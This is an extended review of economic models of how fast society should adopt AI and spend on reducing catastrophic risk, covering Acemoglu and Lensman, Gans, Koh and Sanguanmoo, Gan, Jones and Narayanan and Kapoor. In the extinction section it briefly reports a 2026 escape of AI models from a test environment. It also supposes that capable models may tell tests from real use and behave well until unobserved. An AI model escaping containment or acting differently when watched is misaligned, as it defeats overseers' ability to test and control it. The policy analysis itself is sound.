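Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much harm they could do, and the least dangerous ones should adopt first. Adoption speeds up because expected damage is proportional to the probability of a disaster. When that probability falls from 4% to 2%, society can accept roughly twice as much potential damage, so many more sectors can adopt than when it falls from 20% to 18%.

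### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

Surprisingly, the last two columns show that a technology that improves faster should be adopted sooner, starting after about 9 years instead of 18, but that from about year 22 onward fewer sectors should be using it than the slower one. By year 40 it would double a typical sector's output, yet 70% of sectors should still be waiting.

The reason is that a sector that can't switch back keeps doing damage forever, and the damage grows as AI improves. Damage that starts at $1 a year, grows at 2.6% and is discounted at 4% has a present value of 1 / (0.04 − 0.026), or about $71. If it grows at 3.8%, the present value is $500. If society waits instead, it loses only the gains from those years, and it still gets the much larger gains of later years once it adopts.

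The arithmetic is right, but half of that $500 comes from damage more than 340 years from now. It is hard to believe that a sector would stay stuck with a harmful technology for that long, or that today's policy should assume it will. Acemoglu and Lensman also have to rule out growth above the discount rate, which would make the value of the future infinite. So their model doesn't apply to forecasts of explosive growth, though it does apply to Tyler Cowen's forecast that AI will raise growth to about 2.5%.

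The result also requires damage that grows with AI's abilities. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Online Appendix*, find that if the damage stays fixed, adoption is much quicker, and faster growth makes it quicker still. They think growing damage is more realistic for AI, since a better model writes more convincing disinformation. That seems right for most kinds of misuse, but it is less clear for lost jobs, because a more productive economy can also better afford to compensate people.

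Unregulated firms adopt AI too soon because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, with a dangerous sector among the first. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage its firms don't bear would fix both problems. In one of the paper's examples, damage is measured as a multiple of output, and firms bear only the square root of that multiple. For a sector with damage of three times its output, the tax would start at about 45% of what the sector produces with AI.

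A regulator is unlikely to know enough to set hundreds of such taxes. A simpler policy is to let the less dangerous sectors adopt AI as they like and ban it in the others until a fixed date. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some version of this policy is always better than leaving firms alone. The regulator still has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, but it doesn't have to quantify the danger in each.

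### Gans's objection

In the first example, nobody uses AI for 18 years, yet society becomes twice as confident that it is safe. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, doubts that this could happen. He calls the assumption "lab learning" because it implies that someone can find the harms in a laboratory. Laboratory tests work for drugs and building materials, but much less well where the harm depends on how people respond. A researcher can show that AI makes homework harder to grade, but many schools would have to use AI for some time before anyone could tell whether students then lose motivation, or learn more because each has a private tutor.

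Gans's own model has just two periods. Let *x* be the share of possible AI use that society allows in the first period. Full use brings a benefit *b* in each period, and if AI is harmful it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The prior probability of harm is μ. If AI is harmful, society finds out by the end of the first period with probability *x*. With no use nobody learns anything, and with full use everyone learns the truth. If no harm has shown up, the posterior is

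μ(1 − *x*) / [μ(1 − *x*) + 1 − μ].

Suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 4 and a gain in the second period counts for 0.9 of the same gain in the first. If nobody could learn anything, society should use AI only when the probability of harm is below *b*/*d*, or 25%.

Now take a prior of 30% and suppose that society can stop using AI whenever it likes. Full use in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, but everyone then knows whether AI is harmful. There is a 70% chance that it isn't, in which case society keeps the benefit in the second period, and otherwise it stops. The second period is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63, and the whole plan is worth 0.43. Society should adopt AI fully, despite the expected loss in the first period.

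If knowledge comes from lab research rather than from use, the best policy reverses, even though the numbers are the same. Society can learn while it waits, so it has no reason to accept the expected loss of 0.2. It should hold off in the first period and adopt in the second if researchers have looked hard enough and found nothing.

Full adoption remains worthwhile up to a prior of (1 + β)*b* / (*d* + β*b*), or about 39% with a discount factor β of 0.9. Above that, the expected loss in the first period exceeds the value of the information.

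Learning by doing is less attractive when adoption is irreversible, because society may discover a harm that it can't stop. Take a prior of 20%. With reversible adoption, society should go straight to full use. With irreversible adoption, the best first-period share is

*x* = ½ + (*b* − μ*d*) / [2βμ(*d* − *b*)],

which is about 0.69. If AI is harmful, society has a 69% chance of finding out in time to keep the remaining 31% of uses free of it. If no harm shows up, the probability of harm falls to about 7% and society adopts AI everywhere. This plan is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full adoption at once and 0.18 for no adoption in the first period. The difference of 0.05 between the first two is what society gains by keeping the option open for the other 31%.

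The same calculation for other priors gives these first-period shares:

| Prior probability of harm | Nobody learns anything | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 27% | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Irreversibility doesn't always favor waiting. At 27%, a society that could never learn anything would leave AI alone, but one that learns by doing should use a good deal of it even though it can't take it back. Above roughly 29%, the whole plan is worth less than never adopting AI, and the best share drops from about 0.4 straight to zero. (Gans's January 2024 draft puts the limits at what would be 61% for reversible adoption and 33% for irreversible adoption. These come from mistakes in the algebra, and the draft's own payoffs give 39% and 29%.)

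### Trying AI on a small scale

Gans also wrote the commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, in which he objected to the pause letter. There he draws a more moderate lesson from irreversibility, that people should run more small experiments while they can still limit the damage. His model doesn't quite support this, because a trial with 5% of possible uses has only a 5% chance of revealing a harm in the model, so small trials are nearly useless.

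Real trials often do better than that. A drug trial with a few thousand patients can reveal a side effect that would otherwise hurt millions. Suppose a trial covering 5% of uses would reveal half of all real harms. With the 20% prior and irreversible adoption, it would be worth about 0.45, slightly more than the plan to adopt 69% at once, and it would expose far fewer people. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a policy of this kind. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system immediately or must test it in a restricted setting, and then approves or withdraws the system based on the trial's results.

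Learning in the lab needn't be perfect to justify waiting either. If researchers can find harms without any public use, then in the example with a 20% prior and irreversible adoption, a one-period delay is worthwhile if they would catch more than about 37% of real harms during it. The more practical dispute is therefore about how much a particular test or trial would reveal, which probably differs from one harm to another. Before a model is released, security researchers can test whether it writes working malware, but not how a generation of AI companions will affect friendship.

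Adoption also varies in how reversible it is. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives examples on both sides. Governments got rid of leaded petrol and ozone-damaging refrigerants once the harm was clear. But after the US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, private companies built on that design, and it became the standard for power stations although an alternative was probably safer. Gans infers that regulators should usually avoid bans and instead make developers liable for the harm they cause, so that developers take the risk into account from the beginning. This is sensible for harms a company can pay for, but it does little about extinction, because no company or court would be left afterwards.

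Gans mainly discusses lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he has the stronger argument on at least the first two. Nobody could have predicted much about them from a laboratory. It is also too late for society to wait decades before using AI, since ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption may help people learn, and say this could justify trying the technology in a few sectors.

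But Gans's argument doesn't apply as directly to the pause letter as he suggests. He describes the letter as calling for a pause on adoption, but it asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. People could have kept using GPT-4 and learning from it throughout the six months. They would have missed only what they needed its successors to learn.

### Regulating a firm that knows more than the regulator

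In the models so far, society learns as a single agent. In practice, developers learn first and may not share what they find. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, also of MIT, ask what a regulator should do if it can't tell what a firm will discover, or how fast.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a firm that develops a technology step by step, can't undo a step and always wants to go further than society would. They look for the policy that gives society the best worst-case result across all the ways the firm might learn. That policy is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard limit on how far the firm may go, with no extra charge for development below the limit.

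Below the limit, the firm can respond to what it learns. If it finds something bad enough to make it stop, society would also want it to stop, because the firm is keener to continue than society is. The fixed fee doesn't distort this decision, since the firm pays the same amount however far it goes. The limit protects society against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the next step brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4, of which the firm pays only 2. Society should stop once the probability of harm is above 25%, but the firm will continue until it reaches 50%. A firm that thinks the probability is 40% will take the step, and if nothing goes wrong, it will think harm slightly less likely when it considers the next one.

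This is most dangerous when harms are rare and extreme, because a long period without harm is then quite likely even if the technology is harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard limit, for instance under a tax on each step, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, the firm chooses how far to scale up the technology by each date and can never scale it back down. It learns more as the scale increases and as time passes, and some side effects may appear only after a technology has run at a large scale for long enough. This is more realistic than assuming only one kind of learning, and it means that neither a permanent pause nor a rush to full scale will reveal everything.

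They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale at each date that the regulator raises as it learns more. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. Using the figures from Gans's example with a 20% prior and irreversible adoption, it would start with a cap of 0.69. A firm would go up to the cap if its private tests went well and stop short of it if they went badly.

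Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society then does at least as well as if the regulator had run the technology itself, whatever the firm learns. If the firm goes slower than the cap, it has either found bad news or sees some value in keeping its options open, and society benefits even more from the slower pace than the firm does. They also prove that, when the technology has finitely many possible levels, the cap is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would always still want to follow later. This matters because a firm that expects the regulator to give way has little reason to obey.

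The guarantee assumes that the regulator can see how far each firm has gone and enforce the cap, and that the firm is more inclined to take risks than society is. It also assumes that there is only one firm, so the cap can't hand the lead to a rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be. They call the 2023 letter "premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. That is some evidence for learning by doing, but a good outcome doesn't show that going ahead was a good bet in 2023.

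### Every answer starts from a prior

Koh and Sanguanmoo's policies are robust to ignorance about what the firm will learn, but not about whether the technology is harmful, because the regulator and the firm start with the same prior and the position of the cap depends on it. Acemoglu and Lensman also need a prior, as does Gans, and all of these models list the possible outcomes in advance. In Knight's terms, then, the models are about risk. They show how irreversibility affects a decision when people have probabilities, but not what people should do without them.

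This matters because the advice changes so much with the prior. In Gans's example with irreversible adoption, the right first-period share is 1 if the prior is 10%, 0.69 if it is 20%, and zero if it is 30%. Someone who could defend only a range from 10% to 30% could therefore justify full, partial or no adoption in the first period. They could choose among these with a rule such as maxmin expected utility, which here uses only the top of the range and so would rule out adoption. But the advice would then depend on the rule, which they would have to defend separately.

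Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% prior by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, which was about 10%, to allow for lesser misuses. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of such estimates therefore applies to the example, though not to the general results. With a prior of 1% instead, and AI that improves by 2.6% a year, the first sectors should adopt after about 2 years instead of 18, and the last after about 9 instead of 43. The timetable with the 20% prior looks like a long moratorium, while the one with the 1% prior is probably slower than actual adoption, but not drastically slower.

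Years without a disaster make society more confident only because it assumes that a disaster, if one were coming, would have a 5% chance of arriving each year from the start. If the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet, we learn much less about it from years of safe experience with weaker ones.

However, the models do support the claim that if a harm is irreversible and people will learn something useful before they have to decide, going slower is worth more than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests. A supporter of precaution can use this claim without an exact probability, but must also be able to say what people will learn. The claim doesn't establish how much slower to go.

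### When nobody is left to learn

Neither side of this debate focuses on extinction. Gans concentrates on harms with recent precedents. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, presents Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slowing down as one about "non-existential risks". Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge in a footnote that their way of adding up output and damage may not suit existential risk. It makes society indifferent between a certain loss of 1% of its output and a 1% chance of losing everything, but few people would be indifferent if they could lose their lives.

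Extinction also doesn't depend on how many sectors use AI. In both adoption models, keeping AI out of half the economy halves the possible damage. But if one system at one company could escape control and kill everyone, keeping AI out of schools wouldn't prevent it. The share of sectors using AI is then the wrong thing to limit, and the abilities of the most powerful systems matter more.

Gans's case for learning by doing fails completely if the first sign of harm is the catastrophe itself. In his example with a 30% prior and reversible adoption, going ahead is worth 0.43 if society learns and −0.38 if it doesn't. The whole difference of 0.81 comes from being able to stop in the second period if AI turns out to be harmful, which is impossible after an extinction. People who survive a risky step do learn that it was safe, but only after taking it.

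Using AI can still teach people about an existential danger if smaller failures come first, like the escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment in 2026. Years without such warnings are more reassuring the more likely it is that a warning would precede a catastrophe. Suppose the prior probability that AI is on course for a catastrophe is 20%. If nine in ten catastrophes would come after a clear warning, and there has been none, the probability falls to about 2%. If only one in ten would, it falls to about 18%.

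Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. It depends partly on whether AI systems first try to deceive people while they are still clumsy enough to get caught. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a capable one might behave well until it no longer had to. To the extent that dangerous and safe systems behave alike, we can't tell them apart through either laboratory tests or wide use.

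For an existential danger, learning by waiting therefore looks better than learning by wide adoption, but only if people do research during the wait, because time alone won't show whether a system that doesn't exist would be safe. Researchers might learn to read a model's goals from its internal workings, or find training methods that keep working as models become more capable. Some of that research requires studying powerful models, so a complete halt to training could slow it down. Economic Policy is right that a pause is justified by what people learn about the harms while it lasts. It concludes that if people can't learn in that time, they should push ahead unless they are really worried. That is a large exception, because most people who want a pause are really worried.

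Waiting may also be valuable because it gives people time to make AI safer, even if they learn nothing about the odds of harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that their speed limit still works if a harmful technology can become safe over time, for example through safety research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University (not to be confused with Gans), builds a model around this possibility. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government can promise both to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below about 1% and to delay AI by no more than a year, to avoid losing the lead to a rival. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

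In Gans's main scenario, the final and most powerful system would be about 57 times too dangerous without any protection, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a lab's computing power, so the work needs at least 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so a year's delay would give the lab 30. The government can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. If it is half as productive, the work takes at least 34 months, and the government has to break one of them.

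Gans suggests putting all computing power into safety research first, then repeating the normal path of development. A lab's computing power quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late can repeat the path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, leaving the rest for more safety research. At the lowest productivity for which the policy fulfils both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers would lose all the service they would have had in the first two years, and 13% of what they would have had over five.

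Unlike the others, Gan doesn't assign a probability to the main unknown. The government only has to name the lowest productivity it can't rule out, and its promises must hold for that figure and anything higher. This is closer to the position of a real regulator, who might be able to defend a minimum but not a full set of odds. The estimate of the danger is still guesswork. The 75% and the assumed effect of safety research are both illustrative judgments by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. If the starting risk were much lower, the same loss of service would reduce it by much less, and a government would again have to decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk.

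## Charles Jones's estimates of how much risk to accept and how much to spend

Any government that tries to make AI safer has to decide how much money or delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to work this out with standard economic tools. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he asks how much it is worth paying to make that chance smaller. He doesn't claim to know the chance of extinction, and describes the yearly risks in the first paper as "completely made up". But his models can show when a decision depends on the probability of catastrophe and when it depends on something else.

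### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In the simpler of the 2023 paper's two models, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to use AI, after which consumption stays constant. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing all future years is therefore as bad as consuming 6% less in every one of them. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10%, so it is worth a 1% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is equivalent to 12% of consumption, and society should never use AI.

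If AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should keep using it until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, which gives logarithmic utility, society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction would be 33%. With a coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. With a coefficient of 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%.

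Curvature matters so much because it determines how much extra consumption can add to the value of life. If a year of being dead has a value of 0 and a year of average American life has a value of 6, then with logarithmic utility every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7, however rich people already are, and ten doublings bring the value to about 13. With a coefficient of 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, and the total never reaches 7. People at 6 would therefore lose 6 by dying but could gain no more than 1 from any amount of money. Even if AI would make them infinitely rich overnight, they should refuse a gamble with more than a 1-in-7 chance of death.

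In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and the whole risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. These are the largest chances of extinction that society should accept:

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
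| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7%, half of 1 in 7, because ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same benefit.

The last column is much higher because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones supposes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At his discount rate, this raises the present value of the years people live by a third. A 25% chance of losing everything exactly cancels that gain, since three-quarters of four-thirds is one. If society hardly discounts the future, the acceptable risk rises above 90%.

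Whether society needs a precise probability therefore depends on what AI would bring. If AI brings only growth and the coefficient is 2, the cutoff is about 5%, and the AI experts in the forecasting tournament gave estimates well above and well below that. If AI also halves mortality, most of their estimates are below the cutoff, and it matters much more whether the medical forecast is right. Jones also assumes that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and their view would lower all these cutoffs.

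Later work shows that the acceptable risk depends heavily on the value of life as well as on curvature. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) assume that AI raises growth to 30% and that society discounts the future at 3% a year. They find an acceptable risk of 45% with logarithmic utility but only 0.28% with a coefficient of 1.5. (One sentence in the paper misprints the second figure as 0.0028%.) But they measure consumption against a minimum so low that people today consume about 47,000 times as much, so with a coefficient of 1.5 a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With Jones's value of life and their other assumptions, the acceptable risk at that coefficient is about 16%.

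Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes furthest in the other direction. He counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average, and supposes that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400. Launching it immediately would increase their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. These figures compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, he often recommends waiting, usually for less than ten years. Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances.

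### How much should society spend?

In his second paper, Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI and estimates how much they should spend on reducing the danger. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones also points out that Americans cut their economic activity by almost 4% of GDP in response to Covid, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

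The Covid comparison shows that people will give up a lot to avoid a risk of that size, but they could see deaths falling when they stayed at home. Nobody knows how much AI safety a given sum would buy. Jones therefore has to assume a figure. In his main example, the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1%, and no amount of money could remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

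| Assumption | Lower value | Share of GDP | Higher value | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. With risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best level was at least 1% in 87% of the simulations.

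These results are hard to reconcile with valuing a life at $10 million. In the main example, each American gives up about $136,000 over the decade to reduce the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $33,000. The March 2025 draft appears to mix up its units. It treats the decade as a single period and counts ten years of sacrifice as one, but it measures the value of life in years. If we count all ten years, a dollar spent on safety in the main example buys about 40 cents' worth of protection at best, so society should spend nothing. The chance of extinction would have to exceed about 2.5% before any spending was worthwhile, and in most of the simulations the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones was still reporting the same results in January 2026, when he told Gilson (2026) that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending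 now".

Jones may well be right about that, but for a different reason. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times column, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. Jones's formula implies that $1 billion, about ten times as much, would remove only one part in 90,000 of the danger. This seems far too pessimistic for such a small field. The formula is based on spending a whole year's GDP, which makes it a poor guide to the effect of the first billion dollars, because the first few hundred researchers probably achieve much more per dollar than the last few hundred thousand would.

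### The break-even probability

It is more useful to calculate a program's break-even probability, the risk at which it just pays for itself. The loss to prevent is the lives of 340 million Americans, worth $3,400 trillion at $10 million each. Spending 1% of GDP a year, at about $310 billion, comes to $3.1 trillion over a decade. Leaving aside growth and discounting, the break-even probabilities are as follows:

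| Total cost over ten years | Removes 1% of the risk | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.003% | 0.0003% | 0.00006% |
| $100 billion | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.006% |
| $3.1 trillion | 9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Suppose reasonable people's estimates of the risk run from 0.1% to 10%. A $100 billion program that removed a tenth of the risk would be worthwhile even on the lowest estimate, so they could agree to pay for it without settling who was right. A $3.1 trillion program that also removed a tenth would break even if the risk were 0.9%. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% should reject it and someone who put it at 10% should support it, so the choice would depend on whose estimate was right. If the $3.1 trillion removed only a hundredth of the risk, nearly everyone should reject the program.

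The $100 billion program is another exception to premise A2 of the case against costly precaution, but a government would still have to justify its lower bound on the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly ask what evidence rules out a risk of 0.001%, at which the program would waste money. Their objection to Pascal's wager is weaker here because the program breaks even at a probability of 0.03%.

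The government also has to defend its estimate of what the money would achieve. People could easily disagree about this by a factor of a hundred too, since it depends on the productivity of safety research, the main unknown in Gan's model. But they can combine the two unknowns into one, the absolute reduction in risk. Spending 1% of GDP for a decade is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.09 percentage points, whether by removing a tenth of a 0.9% risk or a hundredth of a 9% risk.

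Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, suggests in his discussion of Jones's spending paper that a government facing unknown probabilities might use maxmin expected utility. If only the risk is in doubt, this rule uses the highest estimate of the risk and favors spending. But if the government also can't rule out that the research would achieve nothing, the worst case is a high risk and wasted money. Under the rule, the government would then spend nothing, which is a strange response to a danger that might be very large.

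### Weitzman, Nordhaus and unlimited losses

Economists had a similar argument about climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman of Harvard argued that the small chance of extreme warming could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so they can't be confident that extreme responses are very rare. Suppose each further step of warming is half as likely as the one before but does three times as much harm. Each step then adds more to the expected loss than the last, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" implies that society should therefore be willing to pay almost anything for a little security.

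William Nordhaus of Yale replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The probability of extreme outcomes has to fall slowly enough as they become more extreme, and the harm has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again. People do not spend unlimited sums to avoid remote catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, and societies that see the climate getting worse can change course. Weitzman accepted that limiting the loss would remove the infinity, but replied that the answer would then depend heavily on the limit.

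Jones sets the limit at $10 million for each living person, so his results are finite. Weitzman's reply still applies because that limit leaves out everyone not yet born. When Jones counts as many future people as there are people alive today, his recommended spending rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. Both percentages have the unit problem, but counting more people does raise the recommended spending. Unlimited benefits cause the opposite problem. With logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones rejects as unappealing.

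### Does a $10 million life apply to extinction?

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, calls Jones's main conclusion seemingly incontrovertible, but doubts that governments would act on it. She considers asteroid defense, where the probabilities are much better founded. By her rough estimate, the United States has spent about $3 billion to lower the chance of losing its population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. This implies a value of about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for people with ten fewer years to live. Most Americans support asteroid defense, so she suggests they may find such small probabilities hard to judge.

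The comparison with Covid shows how governments act, which doesn't establish how they should act. It does show that free-riding is a bigger problem for AI safety than it was for vaccines. A country that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first, but preventing extinction protects everyone, including those who paid nothing, so other countries may leave the United States to pay for AI safety. If the United States slows its own developers, other countries may also take more risks to get the benefits sooner.

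Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that fear of extinction can also weaken the motive to prevent it. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance each year that humanity will end has a reason to care less about the distant future, because it may never come. A benefit 50 years away is then worth about 60% of what it would otherwise be. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the more basic objection that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. If it might not, the probability of extinction is lower than the probability of losing control, and a government should use the lower figure in the break-even calculation.

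### Paying for safety without stopping AI

These spending figures don't show that governments should halt AI development. A halt would delay any reduction in deaths that AI might bring, and the mortality assumption in Jones's growth model gives a rough idea of how many lives would be lost. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each year of delay would lead to the death of one person in 200. To save more of the people now alive than it loses, a one-year halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point, even before counting the lost growth. That is more than five times the reduction needed to justify spending 1% of GDP for a decade. A halt might still be worthwhile, but its supporters have to show that it would lower the risk much more than the spending would.

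Tom Houlden tests a shorter delay in *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), his extension of Jones's growth model. He supposes that AI would bring 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that a six-month pause would lower that yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if utility has little curvature and either society discounts the future very little or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. Greater curvature makes people more cautious, and in the model cautious people use AI for only a few years anyway, so they benefit less from making each year slightly safer.

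Paying for safety isn't always separate from slowing AI. Lashkari notes that most leading proposals for reducing the danger would also affect the pace of development. Safety researchers need computing power, which a lab can take either from customers or from building stronger models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares these two options. In one scenario, the lab takes computing power from customers, who give up 11.5% of the services they would have received over 18 months of rapid progress, and uses it for safety, most heavily at the start. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with, without delaying any new model.

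Slowing development as well would lower the risk by less than one further percentage point for the same loss to customers. With a larger sacrifice, taking computing power for safety from research does less harm than taking it from customers. This is also true if research already uses more than about 64% of a lab's computing power, because a given cut then causes less delay. One leading lab's accounts for 2026 suggest that at least 73% of its computing spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. For a lab like that, building the next model more slowly may be the least harmful way to free computing power for more safety research.

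## Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative: resilience instead of restriction

Charles Jones asks how much a country should pay to make AI less dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of the effort into the systems and organizations around AI, such as hospital networks, companies that make DNA to order and agencies that respond when something goes wrong. They call the goal resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever its source. In an earlier essay, they argued that governments shouldn't rely on extinction probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they explain what governments should do instead.

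Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it will remain a tool under human control and will change the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. After Edison opened his first central power station, electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, but they admit they could be wrong and want policies that allow for that.

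### Measures that suit either future

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that can't tell whether AI will stay normal is unlikely to succeed by compromising, because the two kinds of danger call for opposite measures. A government trying to contain a superintelligence would want only a few developers, so that it could watch them closely. But to guard against terrorists, monopolies and officials who abuse AI, it would want to spread the technology widely, so that nobody has too much power and defenders have good tools.

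| Measure | If AI stays a controllable tool | If AI could escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early-warning systems | Helps | Helps |
| Open models, more competitors, several regulators | Helps | May make control harder |
| Licenses for developers, bans on open models | Concentrates power | May help to contain the AI |

They call measures like those in the first row "no regret" policies, and add others such as hiring technical experts for government and protecting the free press. They also cautiously recommend open models and more competition, and they want governments to be ready to change course.

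Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should make reducing uncertainty a goal. Researchers know little about how criminals use AI. The AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it misses failures that journalists never hear about. A government could pay for better research, require companies to report failures and tell researchers what kind of evidence it would act on. For open models, for example, it could ask for evidence of marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people could do without it. If a would-be poisoner has a 2% chance of success with a search engine and 2.5% with the model, the marginal risk is half a percentage point.

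Narayanan and Kapoor would also consider how any other AI policy affects the supply of evidence. Open models let outside researchers study AI risks, while a company that keeps its model on its own servers can more easily see how people use it.

In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of resilience. Security experts would use AI to probe the computer systems of hospitals, schools and power grids, so that the owners could fix weaknesses before criminals found them. Companies that synthesize DNA would screen their orders more carefully, and authorities would track dangerous materials. Trusted experts would then try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these defenses. All of these measures would be useful against attackers whether or not they used AI.

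DNA screening is a restriction, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept it because it applies to a dangerous purchase and not to a general-purpose tool that millions of people use for other things. So they disagree with supporters of AI restrictions partly about what to restrict.

Resilience also has a limit as a defense against extinction, because nobody would be left to recover. It can still stop a smaller failure from growing into a catastrophe, which Narayanan and Kapoor include in their definition of resilience.

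### The case against keeping AI in few hands

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow the word "nonproliferation" from nuclear weapons policy for attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing, export controls and bans on open models. They doubt that such limits can work for long. Many organizations publish their methods, and governments can easily afford to train a leading model. As training gets cheaper, a regulator would have to monitor more and more computers. Nuclear controls work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make or hide.

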